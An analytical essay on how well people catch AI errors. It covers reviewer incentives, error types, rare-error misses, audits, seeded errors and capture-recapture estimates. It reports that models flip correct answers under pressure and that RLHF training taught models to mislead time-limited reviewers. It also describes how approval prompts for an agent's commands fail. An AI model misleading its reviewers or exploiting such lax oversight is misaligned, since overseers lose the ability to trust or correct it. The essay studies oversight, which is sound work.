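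A challenge that names an answer changes models' answers more often than one that only expresses doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while insisting on something false changed 15 to 34%. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found the same contrast in correcting small models' errors on short factual questions. For one model, 81 errors remained after a first request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and a new chat corrected none, but telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95%.

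The results probably differ from Lee's because the task was different. A model can work through a multiple-choice question again, but more reasoning won't supply a name it hasn't learned, and Tran's messages also asked for brief answers. In practice, a user who can supply the right answer has already done the checking. Giving the model a source is an intermediate option. In Tran's tests, adding one sentence from a reference text repaired 67 to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 16% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made models drop up to 70% of their right answers, so the user still has to judge whether the source is relevant.

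### Following a wrong answer

Many users accept a chatbot's wrong answer without disputing it, even if they could have found the error themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people at the Wharton School and online. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

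In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. This percentage covers only the puzzles on which they consulted it, not every puzzle it would have gotten wrong. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot would have been wrong, participants consulted it on about 53, following it on 42 and overriding it on 11. They answered the other 47, rightly or wrongly, without consulting it. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time.

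Some of the people who followed a wrong answer from the chatbot would have been wrong anyway, since its errors were ones people tend to make by themselves. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, compared with 31.5% for people whose chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, that 14-point difference implies a drop of about 27 points on those puzzles. By this estimate, in roughly a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would otherwise have answered correctly.

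Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it more than a way to save effort, because a fluent answer can suppress the doubt that would normally make someone stop and think. In support of this, they report that people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender, even if the person thought hard and fell for the same trap, so their measure doesn't show how much people scrutinised the answers.

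In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when it was right, and followed it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, and overrode it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
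| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Overrides of wrong answers more than doubled, while people followed right answers slightly more often, so participants were not simply becoming more contrary. But everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, so we can't tell which of them worked. The bonus gives people more reason to make an effort. People can also learn from the feedback that the chatbot is unreliable, which would lead to more overrides even if overriding took no effort. Adding a group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback would separate the effects.

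Even with both, participants followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they received. This could be a reasonable choice under Holstein and colleagues' rule for accepting an AI's answer. Participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone, and the chatbot was right about half the time. When a right answer earns 20 cents, that 14-point difference in accuracy is worth about 3 cents, leaving the lottery aside. A participant who would give up more than that to avoid working out a puzzle does better to accept the chatbot's answer. Participants in the group without a bonus had only the satisfaction of being right as a reason to check.

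## Which errors get past review

To remove an error from an AI's output, a reviewer has to look at the output properly, see the error and act on it. The chance that the error survives is therefore

Survival = 1 − P(look) × P(see, if looking) × P(act, if seen)

Suppose a reviewer properly checks 70% of the wrong outputs, notices the error in 80% of those, and corrects 90% of the errors she notices. She removes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, of the errors, so about half get past her even though she does fairly well at every stage. If she corrected every error she noticed, she would remove about 6 more in every 100. If she instead checked every wrong output, she would remove about 22 more.

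The checking cost lowers P(look). The correction and accountability costs lower P(act), and they also lower P(look), because someone who would not correct an error has no reason to search for it. P(see) depends more on what the reviewer knows and what the error looks like.

The three numbers have to describe the same errors under the same working conditions. Suppose half of the errors are in outputs that reviewers always open, but reviewers can recognise only 20% of those errors. The other half are obvious but are in long reports that reviewers open only 20% of the time. Reviewers then catch 20% of each half. If an organisation took P(look) from its logs and P(see) from a training exercise in which everyone had to read everything, it would get 60% for both. It would multiply them and expect to catch 36% of errors, when it would actually catch 20%.

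### Which step each kind of error defeats

| Kind of error | Example | Term it mainly lowers | Who is likely to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface slip | Two swapped digits in a payment | None of them by much, if the reviewer looks | The customer |
| Right value in the wrong place | Last year's emissions in this year's box | P(see), slightly | Investors who use the figure |
| Rule violation | A figure that the reporting rules exclude | P(see), if the reviewer doesn't know the rule | The company that files the report |
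| Omission | A discharge note with no follow-up appointment | P(see), because nothing on the page is wrong | The patient |
| Plausible reasoning error | Code that passes its tests but fails in an unusual case | P(look) and P(see) | The people who use the software |
| Many small errors | Twenty slightly inaccurate sentences | P(act), because no single one is worth fixing | Every later reader |

The evidence for the first three rows comes mainly from the emissions experiment, in which reviewers caught most digit slips and misplaced figures but fewer than a third of the figures that broke the rules. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* offers some support, finding that clinicians often revise names, doses and details of tests. However, a list of edits includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

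An omission is harder to see because every sentence in the draft can be true. The reviewer has to compare the draft with another record, or with her own idea of what it should contain. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, makes this point. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are easier to catch than omissions because they often make a sentence look odd.

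Omissions also seem to be common. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI scribes on eight recorded consultations and found that omissions were the main type of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, though they may have caught many other omissions, and AI reviewers may miss different errors than people do.

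Reviewers can treat an invented detail differently from an omission. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors edit 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and every doctor except the least experienced deleted that description. Six drafts each left out an item, and 58% of the notes the same doctors had written by hand for those patients left out the same item.

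Song and colleagues infer that the missing items were not very important. The doctors may also tend to overlook the same items the AI omits, in which case their review would not restore them. Editing may even have introduced new omissions. Independent doctors rated the edited notes as more concise than the unedited drafts, but slightly less complete (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and slightly less correct.

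A plausible reasoning error can also discourage people from looking for errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to build six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

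The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair rather than checking. Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only a few people. Some participants checked for problems but ran tests that could not expose the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Asking programmers whether they were sure would not have helped much, because in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, their confidence in the solution was 4 or 5 out of 5.

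In judgement tasks, the AI's answer can affect what an expert sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A radiologist has to record a category either way, so agreeing with the AI saves little work in entering an answer. The drop probably overstates how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy compared with working alone, because correct suggestions can raise the first figure in each pair.

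When errors are hard to notice, making review faster may do little to help people catch them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants who had a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

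Small errors, by contrast, survive because reviewers decide they aren't worth fixing. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used AI to write their notes reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, and 16% said they corrected 10% of the documentation or less. Leaving each small error can make sense for the doctor, even when the errors together waste more of other people's time than the doctor saves. Suppose a document has 20 slightly inaccurate sentences, each of which would take a minute to fix and wastes ten seconds of each reader's time. The reviewer saves 20 minutes by leaving them alone, but 50 readers lose almost three hours in total.

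### Why a better model can leave more errors

Which errors get past review depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the type of error, because the error rate also affects P(look). In the 1,000-record example, a check takes 50 cents' worth of effort and exposes 80% of errors, and each correction saves the reviewer $13. Under the check-then-correct rule, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 0.50/(0.8 × 13), or about 4.8%.

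Now suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%.

| | 5% wrong | 4% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 records | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Average gain from a 50-cent check | $0.52 | $0.42 | $0.10 |
| Does the reviewer check? | Yes | No | No |
| Surviving errors | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer's total cost | $680 | $560 | $140 |
| Employer's loss at $200 per surviving error | $2,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

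The better model makes fewer errors, but its unchecked records contain four times as many errors as the old model's checked ones. Its error rate has to fall to 1% before the two sets of records are equally accurate. The reviewer is better off after each improvement and has no reason to complain.

Real reviewers would not all stop checking at the same point. If their checking costs range evenly from 30 to 70 cents, the share who check falls from 55% to 29% as the model improves, and surviving errors rise only from 28 to 31. Even so, the model's error rate has to fall to 2.8% before fewer errors survive than at 5%. An organisation could pay to cut its model's error rate almost in half and still have as many errors in its records.

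Reviewers may also be slow to respond to a better model. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis suggesting that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. If all the reviewers in the example kept checking at 4%, only 8 errors would survive. Their excessive caution would benefit the employer but require extra effort from the reviewers.

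The best-known test of this idea is an older experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. The recruiters judged each applicant's mathematical ability, and he compared their judgments with the applicant's score on an international test. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on the applications, put in less effort and were less accurate than those with weaker AI.

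Dell'Acqua's model resembles the choice Holstein and colleagues describe between accepting an AI's answer and working it out, but assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Suppose a recruiter makes the effort only if it raises his chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. With an AI that leaves him 70% sure, he does the work and is always right. With one that leaves him 85% sure, he follows the AI and is wrong 15% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming effort always works exaggerates the effect, but a less extreme version has the same tension between the AI's accuracy and the recruiter's effort.

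The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of lost effort than a rise in errors getting past review would have been. A recruiter with a better AI receives fewer wrong recommendations, so following them blindly does less harm. Accuracy still fell, so the lost effort must have outweighed the better advice. The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters, which makes sense if they would have noticed more by looking carefully. But when the AI was perfect, experience lowered accuracy. Every mistake in that group came from overriding correct advice, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation.

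Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. To see how this can happen in the records example, suppose the employer pays a bonus for every record that is right after review. At an error rate of 4%, a bonus of $2.63 per record makes checking worthwhile. At 1%, the bonus has to be $49.50, and the employer pays it on 998 records to get 8 errors corrected. Paying only for errors caught would cost $396 in total, but someone would have to confirm that each one was a real error.

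People waste less effort on correct outputs if they are sent only the cases in which the AI is unsure. More of these outputs are wrong, so people have more reason to check them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers helped people considerably when it was right and gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though they had been sent these cases because the AI was unsure.

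### People miss rare errors more often

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer who keeps looking catches 80% of errors, however rare they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that this is too optimistic. In these experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

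Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger increases in the evidence people needed, so the true average increase may be smaller than the published one.

It is partly reasonable for reviewers to need more evidence of a mistake when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 60% of wrong letters and 5% of right ones. If half the letters are wrong, a letter with the phrase has a 92% chance of being wrong. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 39%, and if 1% are wrong, it is 11%. A reviewer who learns that odd phrases are usually harmless will stop pursuing them, and some real errors will get through.

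*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on missed targets.

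If this is right, rare errors survive mainly because P(look) falls, even while the reviewer's eyes are on the screen. The two explanations are also hard to separate statistically. A person who presses "nothing there" while distracted may produce results much like those of someone who has become reluctant to report a target. But the difference matters to an employer, because training people to recognise errors won't help if they aren't paying attention.

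Fewer errors can get past review even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, 50 errors get past review. If 2% are wrong and reviewers miss 40%, only 8 do. When the error rate falls, the number of missed errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor. That happened in the records example because reviewers stopped checking, which raised the miss rate from 20% to 100%.

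Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people in one study missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one. At that miss rate, a majority vote can miss more targets than a single reviewer. If three people each have a 55% chance of missing a target, independently of one another, the majority misses it 57% of the time. Acting whenever any of the three reports a target would reduce the misses to 17%, but cause more false alarms.

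Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because this feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Most reviewers get no such feedback at work, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

Recent experience may also matter. In the coding experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there had been a correct task in between. This is only a hint that a visible failure makes programmers more careful for a short time. The second group contained just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between hidden defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one.

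### Messages from doctors to patients

Doctors in some health systems now review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor fixed all four.

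Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four very different errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only five caught the ketoacidosis.

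We would expect doctors to catch the misspelling much more often than the misdiagnoses, based on the table of error types. But the average miss rate was so close to the minimum of 65% that they must have missed the misspelling nearly as often. A low P(look) could explain this. If doctors read only 40% of drafts carefully, even an error that every careful reader sees will get past review 60% of the time, and differences between types of error will shrink. This explanation is only a guess, because the study had one example of each type and 20 doctors.

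Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least 20% of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit log would count those messages as reviewed and improved, even though a patient with a blood clot would still have received the wrong advice.

The experiment could understate or overstate the share of errors that doctors miss. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which is probably more than doctors see in practice, and doctors might miss an even larger share when errors are rarer. But the patients were fictitious, and a doctor who knows the child has more reason to read carefully and may remember something that contradicts the draft.

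### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use a coding agent may have to approve its commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task.

The same people can evidently disagree with the same AI when they have a reason to. A plan is more likely to need changing than a routine command, and a bad plan can waste an hour of work, so checking it is more likely to be worthwhile. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user wants something slightly different, so the gap doesn't prove that users read plans carefully. Most of the approved commands were probably safe.

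Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to a dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

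Users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary work, when nearly all the commands are presumably harmless. After 50 prompts, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often, 5% of the time, so the approval step was providing almost no protection. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, whereas a developer who approves the wrong command at work may lose her own files. Anthropic did not state in the announcement that the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the fall from 17% to 5% may be partly due to a higher share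 of quick clickers among those who reached the fiftieth prompt, rather than to fatigue.

The refusal rate also combines all three terms of the formula. A tester who approved the command might not have read it, might have read it without understanding the danger, or might have understood the danger and not cared because the machine was only a test environment. Asking testers right afterwards what they had approved would separate the first two groups from the third.

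Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For the commands these settings cover, P(look) is zero at the moment of approval, however alarming the command is.

### When the reviewer gains from the error

In the cases so far, an error either harms the reviewer or makes no difference to her. But some errors benefit the person who is supposed to correct them. Suppose software fills in a tax form for someone whose tax rate is 20%. If it overstates her income by $1,000, leaving the error costs her $200, but if it understates her income by the same amount, leaving the error saves her $200.

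In the check-then-correct rule, L is the reviewer's own loss from an error, and here it is negative because she gains from the error. The rule predicts that she will leave the error even if she has seen it and could fix it with one click, unless she fears a penalty or cares about being honest. The direction of an error may also affect whether she checks for it, since people recheck the form after a surprisingly high tax bill but may not after a pleasant refund. She may also find it easier to leave a false number that the software supplied than to type one herself.

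This follows from the model and is not an experimental finding. A researcher could test it by planting errors of equal size in both directions on otherwise identical forms, then comparing how often people correct errors in each direction. To separate P(see) from P(act), the researcher could pay some participants to find errors without asking them to change the form.

If the prediction holds, review can bias the results of an unbiased system. Suppose the software makes 100 errors of $200 each, 50 in filers' favour and 50 against them, so the errors cancel out. Filers correct 80% of the errors that cost them money and 40% of those that benefit them. That leaves 10 errors against filers and 30 in their favour, so the treasury loses $4,000 even though review removed 60 errors.

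## Estimating the errors nobody reported

A real tax office would see only the 60 corrections. It would have no record of the 40 remaining errors, or of how many of them favoured the filer, because an error that nobody disputes looks the same in a log as a correct answer.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers correct 10 of the errors. An analyst who counts every accepted output as right will estimate the AI's accuracy at 99%, when it is actually 95%. The finished records are 96% right because 40 errors remain.

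| Errors corrected, out of 50 | AI's accuracy according to the log | AI's real accuracy | Accuracy of the finished records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The apparent accuracy calculated from the log rises as the review gets worse. When the justification requirement in the earlier example stopped reviewers from checking, the employer would have seen the AI's apparent accuracy rise from 96% to 100%. Comparisons between systems can be misleading for the same reason. A system with 20 errors, 16 of them corrected, scores 98.4% and looks worse than this one.

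Overcorrection instead lowers the measured accuracy. If reviewers also changed 40 correct outputs, the log would contain 50 changes, giving a measured accuracy of 95%. That figure happens to be right, but the finished records would contain 80 errors.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to send for review, gives a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews. The same arithmetic works for outputs that reviewers leave unchanged:

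Share of accepted outputs that are wrong = p × (1 − R)/(1 − b)

Here p is the AI's error rate, R is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and b is the share of outputs they change. In the example these are 5%, 20% and 1%, so out of 1,000 outputs, reviewers accept 990, of which 40 (4.04%) are wrong. The log gives b, which equals p × R if reviewers change only wrong outputs. In that case, one more number is enough to work out the rest. A random audit of accepted outputs measures their error rate directly, seeded errors measure R, and a second reviewer allows an estimate of p.

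### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, an organisation pays someone to carefully check a random sample of accepted outputs against their sources. The auditor should have enough time and lose nothing by reporting an error. Ideally, she works out her own answer before seeing the AI's.

Suppose the organisation accepts 100,000 outputs a year and the auditor finds 16 errors in a sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%. The sample needed for a margin of m on either side is roughly

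n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p)/m²

where p is now the error rate among accepted outputs. At 4%, a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 1,475 checks, and half a point takes about 5,900. At 55 seconds each, the average for a right figure in the emissions task, 1,475 checks take about 22 hours, and a careful audit would take longer.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many outputs the auditor checks, and hardly at all on their share of the total. For a batch of 1,000, the 10% sample in the EDPS's checklist means 100 checks, and finding 4 errors would give an interval of roughly 2% to 10% for the error rate. For 100,000 outputs, the same 10% means 10,000 checks, which is more than most purposes require.

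A small audit can still expose a badly misleading log. If 4% of accepted outputs are wrong, 100 checks have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. Finding none is less conclusive, because even with a 3% error rate, 100 checks would find no errors about one time in twenty.

All of this assumes that the auditor is always right. If she catches only 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the right outputs, a true rate of 4% comes out as 4.16%. The total is nearly right by luck, but almost a quarter of the "errors" on her list are not errors. If we know her detection rate s and her false alarm rate f, we can correct the measured rate:

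True rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

Finding s and f requires a smaller set of outputs whose correct answers experts have settled. Beck and colleagues could score their reviewers because experts had already annotated the tables in two steps. An auditor with the same training as the reviewers would probably miss most of the figures that break the reporting rules, however much time she had.

An AI model can audit work quickly and without fear of reprisal, but an organisation should test it on known errors before relying on its error count. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers added errors to data that people had extracted from documents, then had a model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns, citing page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct. Newer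 models may do much better.

### Planting known errors

Seeded errors show what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose an organisation plants 100 errors among 20,000 real outputs, and reviewers catch 20 of them. If reviewers have also corrected 200 real errors, and they catch real errors at the same 20% rate, there were 1,000 real errors and 800 remain.

With only 100 seeds, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, which puts the total between about 690 and 1,500. More seeds would narrow the range, but they would also make errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting 100 seeds in a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 real errors would triple the error rate, so it is better to plant them slowly over several months.

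The estimate also depends on the seeded errors being as hard to catch as the real ones. Beck and colleagues modelled theirs on mistakes a language model had made on similar tables. If they had planted only slips in the digits, they would have measured a catch rate of 82%. Suppose the AI's real errors were 100 rule violations and reviewers caught 31 of them. Dividing 31 by 0.82 would give an estimated total of 38 errors, 7 of them uncaught, when reviewers had actually missed 69.

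To avoid this, an organisation can collect real errors from an audit, sort them by type, and plant each type separately. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test AI reviewers, provides a model for listing them, with the original and altered wording side by side for each type. For example, a speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times in the abstract but stays 2.25 in the results.

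Seeds like this are easy to score because they contradict something else in the document, but that also lets an attentive reader find them without outside knowledge. An AI that misreads a source may repeat its mistake consistently throughout the document, and reviewers will catch a smaller share of those errors than of the seeds.

Reviewers may also find out about the seeds. If they know a test is running this month, they may read more carefully until it ends, and the measured catch rate will be too high for the rest of the year. If they learn to recognise the seeds, perhaps because all of them came from the same template, they can catch those and still miss the real errors. Both problems make the organisation underestimate how many errors survive. Seeding at a low rate all year, with the reviewers' knowledge, avoids the first problem because there is no untested period. Someone also has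 to keep a list of the seeds and remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a customer.

### Comparing two reviewers

Organisations can also estimate the missing errors without planting any, by using *capture-recapture*, a method for counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which examines the method in an unrelated setting, notes that Eick and colleagues brought it to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as one catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects.

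Two people review the same outputs without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose A finds 40 errors, B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B also finds half of all errors, her 30 must be half of the total:

Total errors = 40 × 30/20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen. The Chapman estimate, a common refinement that works better when the numbers are small, gives (41 × 31)/21 − 1, or 59.5. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be from 50 to about 70.

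False alarms raise the estimate. If 5 of B's 30 "errors" were correct outputs that A did not flag, B found only 25 real errors, and the estimate falls to 40 × 25/20, or 50. Someone therefore has to confirm each item on both lists before doing the calculation.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes an error missed by A is no more likely than any other to be missed by B. Suppose there are really 120 errors, and half are in long reports that neither reviewer opens because checking them takes too much effort. Among the other 60, A finds 40 and B finds 30, including 20 that both find. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, which implies that 10 errors remain unseen when there are actually 70.

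Reviewers who work for the same employer usually have the same deadlines, screens and reasons to avoid a dispute, so they tend to leave the same errors unreported. Their lists of errors then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes each reviewer look more thorough than she is.

The estimate can be too low even if both reviewers check everything. Suppose there are 400 errors like those in the emissions task (100 digit slips, 200 figures from the wrong year or scope, and 100 rule violations), and two reviewers catch each type at the rates that Beck and colleagues found. Each reviewer finds 267 errors, and about 195 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 365. Together they have found 339 different errors, which implies that 26 remain, but the true number is 61. Most of those 61 are rule violations, which both reviewers find hard to catch. Calculating a separate total for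 each type would correct the estimate in this example, but it wouldn't help with the long reports that nobody opens.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If A concentrates on numbers and B on wording, their lists may hardly overlap. With only 5 errors in common instead of 20, the formula would give 240.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because an error that everyone misses never gets onto a list. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions, by people and by language models, about which research papers to include in a review. Of the 316 papers later verified as eligible, 84 were in all nine sets and seven were in only one, which in each case was a set chosen by people. The study could not count eligible papers that every original screening method had missed.

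Choosing a second reviewer with different reasons to look helps more. The first could be an ordinary member of staff, and the second someone who has no deadline and earns a fee for every confirmed error. The more thorough the second reviewer is, the closer the method comes to an audit. I would treat an estimate from two ordinary colleagues as a minimum, unless they had divided the work between them.

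### When nobody sees whether the AI was right

These methods all require someone who can tell from an output whether it is wrong. Whether a prediction is wrong may depend on what happens later, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. When a judge denies bail, for example, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because people's earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

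de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, studied what this does to a person's opinion of an AI. In their model, a doctor decides whether to perform biopsies with a machine's advice. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, but if the doctor follows its advice not to operate, she learns nothing. She updates her opinion of the machine only from the cases in which she acts.

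Suppose she may have a better machine, which flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, or a worse one, which flags 80% and 20%. She biopsies only the patients it flags. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the better machine flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. Each correct flag is only slight evidence for the better machine (90% against 80%), while each false alarm is stronger evidence for the worse one, which is twice as likely to flag a healthy patient. So even if she has the better machine, she becomes increasingly certain that she has the worse one. She never sees the results for the 810 healthy patients it rightly cleared, which would have changed her mind.

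de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that someone who always follows the machine can end up wrong about it in either direction. With the numbers in this example, she will decide that the machine is the worse one if fewer than about 40% of patients are ill, and the better one if more than about 60% are, whichever she actually has.

Overruling the machine only partly helps a doctor learn whether its judgement is better than hers. If the machine is better and illness is rare, her opinion never settles. False alarms wear down her trust, so she relies on her own judgement and biopsies some patients the machine had cleared. She finds out that it was right and goes back to following it, until false alarms wear down her trust again. If the machine is worse and illness is common, she may become permanently convinced that it is better. Frequent overrides can therefore come from this kind of learning rather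 than from a dislike of machines.

This is a mathematical result without data from real doctors, and it assumes that the doctor doesn't count the flags. If she did, she would notice that the machine had flagged 180 patients, whereas the worse one would have flagged 260. But few people count how often an AI advises them to do nothing.

Auditors can fill some of the gap with expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions affect which patients have an observable outcome. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' judgments of what would probably have happened to the rest. These judgments are imperfect and could contain the same mistakes as the AI's predictions, but leaving those patients out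 would mean judging the AI on an unrepresentative group.

### Approved errors in training data

Organisations often use reviewed outputs to train the next model. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the old model made 50 mistakes. Reviewers corrected 10 of them, and the other 40 remain in the reviewed data as right answers, so the training data contain four of the old model's mistakes for every correction.

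The mistakes that remain are also the ones people find hardest to catch. At the rates in the emissions task, reviewers would correct 82% of the digit slips and approve 69% of the rule violations. A model trained on the results would probably learn to stop swapping digits but keep breaking the rules. It would make fewer errors, but the same reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

Testing the new model on approved outputs would not expose this. A model that was always right would score 96%, because it would disagree with the 40 approved mistakes, while a model that repeated those mistakes and got everything else right would score 100%. An organisation needs a separate test set with audited answers, even if it contains only a few hundred.

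Chatbots learn from approval more directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgments, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that this training made people with limited time approve more wrong answers and did not make the model better at the tasks.

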